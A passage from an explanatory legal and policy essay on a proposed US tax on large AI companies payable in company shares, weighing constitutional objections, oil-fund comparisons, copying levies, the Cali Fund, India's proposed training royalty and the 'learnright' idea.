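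A statute worded differently could create an enforceable claim. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of their losses in new insurance markets. Congress later refused to appropriate most of the money. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government still owed it and that the insurers could sue for more than $12 billion. A law providing that the Treasury "shall pay" each resident a set share of the fund would be a much stronger basis for a suit, though the claim would be against the government, not OpenAI or Nvidia.

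Even then, Congress could end the payments for later years. In 1960 the Supreme Court let the government stop the Social Security pension of Ephram Nestor, a deported immigrant who had paid into the system for nineteen years. It held that workers have no property right in their future benefits that would prevent Congress from changing the law.

### Taking property or taxing it

The first constitutional objection is that the bill would violate the Takings Clause. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that seizing half a company's stock is confiscation, even if Sanders calls it a tax. Otherwise, he says, the government could take over a house and call the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin also stresses that control is an important part of ownership, and Sanders openly wants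 the public to have it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, answer that the government may tax without paying compensation, and that nothing requires taxpayers to pay in cash. They also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing shares and doesn't take them from their owners. This last argument is weak, because the loss in value harms investors even though they keep their shares.

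Bearer-Friend and Polcz's best precedent is *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax collected in oyster shells. Companies that packed oysters had to give the state a tenth of the empty shells, which it spread on the oyster beds so that young oysters could attach to them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reason that collecting a tax in shares listed on a stock exchange is not a taking, because the shares are so easily sold that they are much like cash. They acknowledge that no court has tested the idea. It would be harder to defend for private companies, which the bill also covers, because their shares have no market price.

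The Court has since read the oyster case more narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that a federal program was a taking. The program made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to keep prices up, 47 percent of it in one year. The government cited the oyster case, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that Maryland's oysters had belonged to the state, so the packers were paying for public property, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers.

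This gives the finding that AI is a "public resource" a possible use. If the companies had made their models out of public property, a demand for part of the result would be more like the demand for oyster shells than the one for raisins. But Congress can't turn private property into public property by declaring it so, and on the law described so far, the public doesn't own the training text. *Horne* also didn't concern a tax, which leaves some room for the bill. Still, five justices would have to accept that shares are more like cash than raisins, which seems unlikely on the present Court.

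The other objection is that the tax may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. Direct taxes include taxes on property but not excises, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from apportionment. If the bill's tax were direct, West Virginia, with about half a percent of the population, would have to supply about $35 billion of the $7 trillion. Few large AI companies are based there, so the tax could not work.

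Bearer-Friend and Polcz call their tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity" to avoid this problem. A 1911 U.S. Supreme Court decision gives them some support. It upheld a federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though Congress measured the tax by their income. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that courts are likely to see their tax as a property tax in its economic effect, and they note that the scope of the apportionment rule is far from certain. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies with American owners, but the majority warned that it was not approving taxes on wealth or holdings.

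Congress could avoid most of this by taxing AI receipts in dollars and letting companies pay in shares at the market price. The tax would then look like an ordinary excise, and a company that didn't want the government as a shareholder could pay cash. It would also raise far less, since one percent of Anthropic's yearly sales would buy only about 0.04 percent of the company.

### The comparison with oil

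Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Norway and Alaska, which Sanders uses as models, already owned or controlled their oil. Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that governments usually create sovereign wealth funds to manage a surplus or windfall, while the United States runs a deficit. Critics on the left and right have warned that a federal fund would mean more borrowing.

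The deficit objection applies more to a plan to buy shares than to one that gets them for free. DeHaven's objection is right about Alaska but only partly right about Norway. Norway has charged no royalties on its oil since 2006, and more than half of the state's oil income in recent years has come from taxes. Oil companies pay the ordinary 22 percent corporate tax and a special tax that brings the total to 78 percent of profits. They can deduct their investments immediately when calculating the special tax, so it falls mostly on economic rent. Norway could tax an industry this way even if it had never owned the industry's raw material.

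Location is a bigger problem for the analogy than legal title. An oil company can't move a Norwegian field to a country with lower taxes, but an AI developer can train its next model almost anywhere. The bill treats some AI companies that merge into foreign ones as American, for instance when the old shareholders still own more than half of the combined company. It can't stop a founder from starting the next company abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, because the customers would still be in the United States.

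### OpenAI's fund and the administration's stakes

OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including those with no investments. The company describes its ideas as early and exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own equity in AI companies, but not half of it.

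In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company and wanted other AI developers to do the same. A person familiar with the matter called the talks very preliminary. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman then complained of inaccuracies in such reports. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea.

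A stake of that size would give the public much less than the bill would. Five percent of Anthropic at its first closing price was worth about $87.5 billion. A fund that paid out 5 percent of that value annually would distribute about $13 per American each year.

President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and the government has since acquired shares in Intel and many other companies. But DeHaven points out that an executive order can't create a fund. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favors creating a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Trump ruled out nationalizing the AI companies in an interview published on October 1, 2026. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I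 could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake.

By early December 2026, the bill had not become law, and no AI developer had publicly agreed to hand over shares. Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans held power.

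A voluntary stake would avoid the constitutional objections, because a company can give away its shares. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption in which companies buy protection from regulation, and warn that any later administration could undo them. Axios observes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A 50 percent stake would make that conflict ten times larger. Under the bill, an independent commission would vote the shares and publish its votes. This would help with secrecy, but the Treasury and the voters who received the checks would still want share prices to rise.

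Avi-Yonah would separate control from raising money. A government that mainly wants control could take a "golden share," a single share with special voting rights, as Britain did when it privatized its utilities. It would then not need a large stake and could raise money with ordinary taxes.

### Levies on copying

Legislatures have charged for the use of shared information before. When people began to copy music at home, copyright owners could not realistically sue each one, so many countries added a small levy to the price of blank tapes and recorders. The levy applied without anyone having to prove that a particular buyer had copied a particular song.

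The American version, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, charges 2 percent on digital recorders and 3 percent on blank media. It does not cover computers, and people stopped buying the devices it does cover. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that it distributes less than $1 million a year to musicians and music companies. Levies elsewhere, mostly in Europe, brought in €804 million in 2014, about a third of it in Germany, where the charge on a consumer's smartphone has been €6.25. A levy on models that took 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train could become as outdated as the American one, which is presumably why the bill requires the Treasury to revise that number every year.

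The legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun have proposed a similar levy on AI. A developer would pay when it trained on certain datasets, or according to how many answers its product gave. Copyright owners would have to come forward and prove that they own the work and that it was copied. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think this would leave out many of the people whose work the companies used.

In Europe, the levy's purpose limits how governments can use it. EU law lets people make private copies only if authors receive fair compensation for the harm. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Spain could not charge the levy on equipment sold to businesses for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying, because that equipment did no such harm. In 2013 the court let Austria give half the money to social and cultural institutions, but only if they actually benefited the authors. Governments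 therefore can't easily use a levy based on harm to authors to fund a dividend for everyone.

### Charging for what is free to copy

The Cali Fund is the closest precedent for a levy on AI training that leaves the data open. Scientists post the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free online databases, so a drug company can develop a product from a Colombian plant without visiting Colombia or asking anyone. In 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty the United States never joined, agreed in Cali, Colombia, that companies profiting from such data should pay into a conservation fund. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities.

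The suggested rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, for companies above a certain size. Academic researchers don't pay, the databases stay free, and nobody has to trace which sequence led to which drug. At the revenue rate, an AI developer with Anthropic's revenue would owe about $68 million a year. If it chose the profit rate, it would owe nothing in a year with a loss.

Supporters of the Cali Fund hoped it would raise up to $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025, and its first payment, late that year, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. The countries had agreed only that companies "should" pay, and few governments have required them to. The World Health Organization has had better results with flu vaccines. Manufacturers that use its network of laboratories contribute a total of $28 million a year, and they need new virus samples from that network every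 season. The Cali Fund can't withhold the genetic sequences from companies that don't pay, because everyone already has them. It needs national laws that require payment, and those laws would be taxes.

Some countries also charge for the use of works whose copyright has expired, an arrangement called the paying public domain. Argentina has done so since 1958 and uses the money for loans and grants to artists. Senegal's 2008 copyright law caps the fee at half the usual rate for protected works. Italy abolished its fee in 1996.

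This kind of fee is the only existing charge that would clearly cover the 1911 encyclopedia. At Senegal's maximum rate, an arts fund could collect $17,500 on the encyclopedia's $35,000 share of $10 billion in rent. Preemption would stop an American state from charging such a fee, though Congress probably could under its taxing power. Unless Congress limited the fee to large commercial users, it would also fall on small publishers who reprint old novels. A developer that objected could leave the encyclopedia out of its training data and lose very little.

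### India's license and the learnright

In a December 2025 working paper, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recommended that AI developers be free to train on any copyrighted work they have lawful access to, in return for a royalty that copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue once they began to sell a model, and a government committee would set the rate. A single nonprofit body would collect the money and pass it on to copyright owners through organizations for each kind of work, such as music or books. Nasscom, India's software industry association, dissented because it wanted training to be free.

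A royalty like this would solve the bargaining problem that defeats data unions, because developers would owe the money by law and nobody would have to organize a strike. If it were based on sales, it would also apply to developers that trained their models abroad.

Distributing the money is the hard part. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that no registry of web writers exists, and that most of the copyrighted text in training data is everyday material, such as posts on Reddit and Facebook. The person who wrote the diabetes answer would have to register it to receive perhaps a few cents. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also worry that a high rate would favor Google over a start-up, while a low one would give writers almost nothing. The pirated novel would fall outside the license because the developer didn't have lawful access to it, so its author could still sue.

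In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) would give copyright owners more power through a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training, separate from the existing rights over copying. Developers could no longer rely on fair use, and an author could refuse a license whatever the price offered. Pasquale, Malone and Ting expect the market to set reasonable fees because AI systems can learn from so many sources.

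Under a learnright, forum writers who explain the same facts would undercut one another until the price of an answer was close to zero, which would benefit developers and leave most writers with little. The right would mostly help people whose work has no close substitute, such as publishers of breaking news. The encyclopedia would stay free, and the public would get no share.

### What theories of ownership add to a statute

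A tax needs no theory of ownership, but the doctrines still affect the politics, because people accept a charge more readily if they think the company owes something. Somin objects that the argument from collective knowledge would justify confiscating almost anything, including a house or a refrigerator, since all production builds on what other people discovered. This objection is hard to answer when it is aimed at a right to half the stock, but it is weaker against a modest tax, because governments already tax houses and refrigerators.

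The legal theory behind a claim also affects who should benefit. Unjust enrichment supports paying writers, including foreign ones, a damaged commons supports paying the people who maintain sites such as Wikipedia, and public ownership supports paying everyone equally. Bearer-Friend and Polcz try to include all these groups by arguing that every person has an equal claim, because AI companies drew on our conversations, faces and voices. But the fund would pay only Americans, and a novelist whose book was on a pirate site would get the same check as someone who had written nothing. Somin is right that the bill would not specifically help people whose work the companies used illegally, although they could still sue.

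The doctrines offer little protection against repeal. The Chicago harbor case limited what a legislature could do with a lakebed, and no court has extended that limit to a federal investment fund. Congress could change the fund's terms or spend its principal, even though the bill calls it a trust fund. A constitutional amendment protecting the principal, like Alaska's, would prevent Congress from spending it.

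A legislature could better protect the public's share by giving each resident shares outright. A later Congress that wanted them back would have to pay for them under the Takings Clause, which Somin also uses against the bill. Bessent's plan for children's accounts is closer to this than Sanders's commission is. However, owners could sell their shares. People short of money would sell first, and after some years the shares might belong mostly to people who would have bought them anyway.
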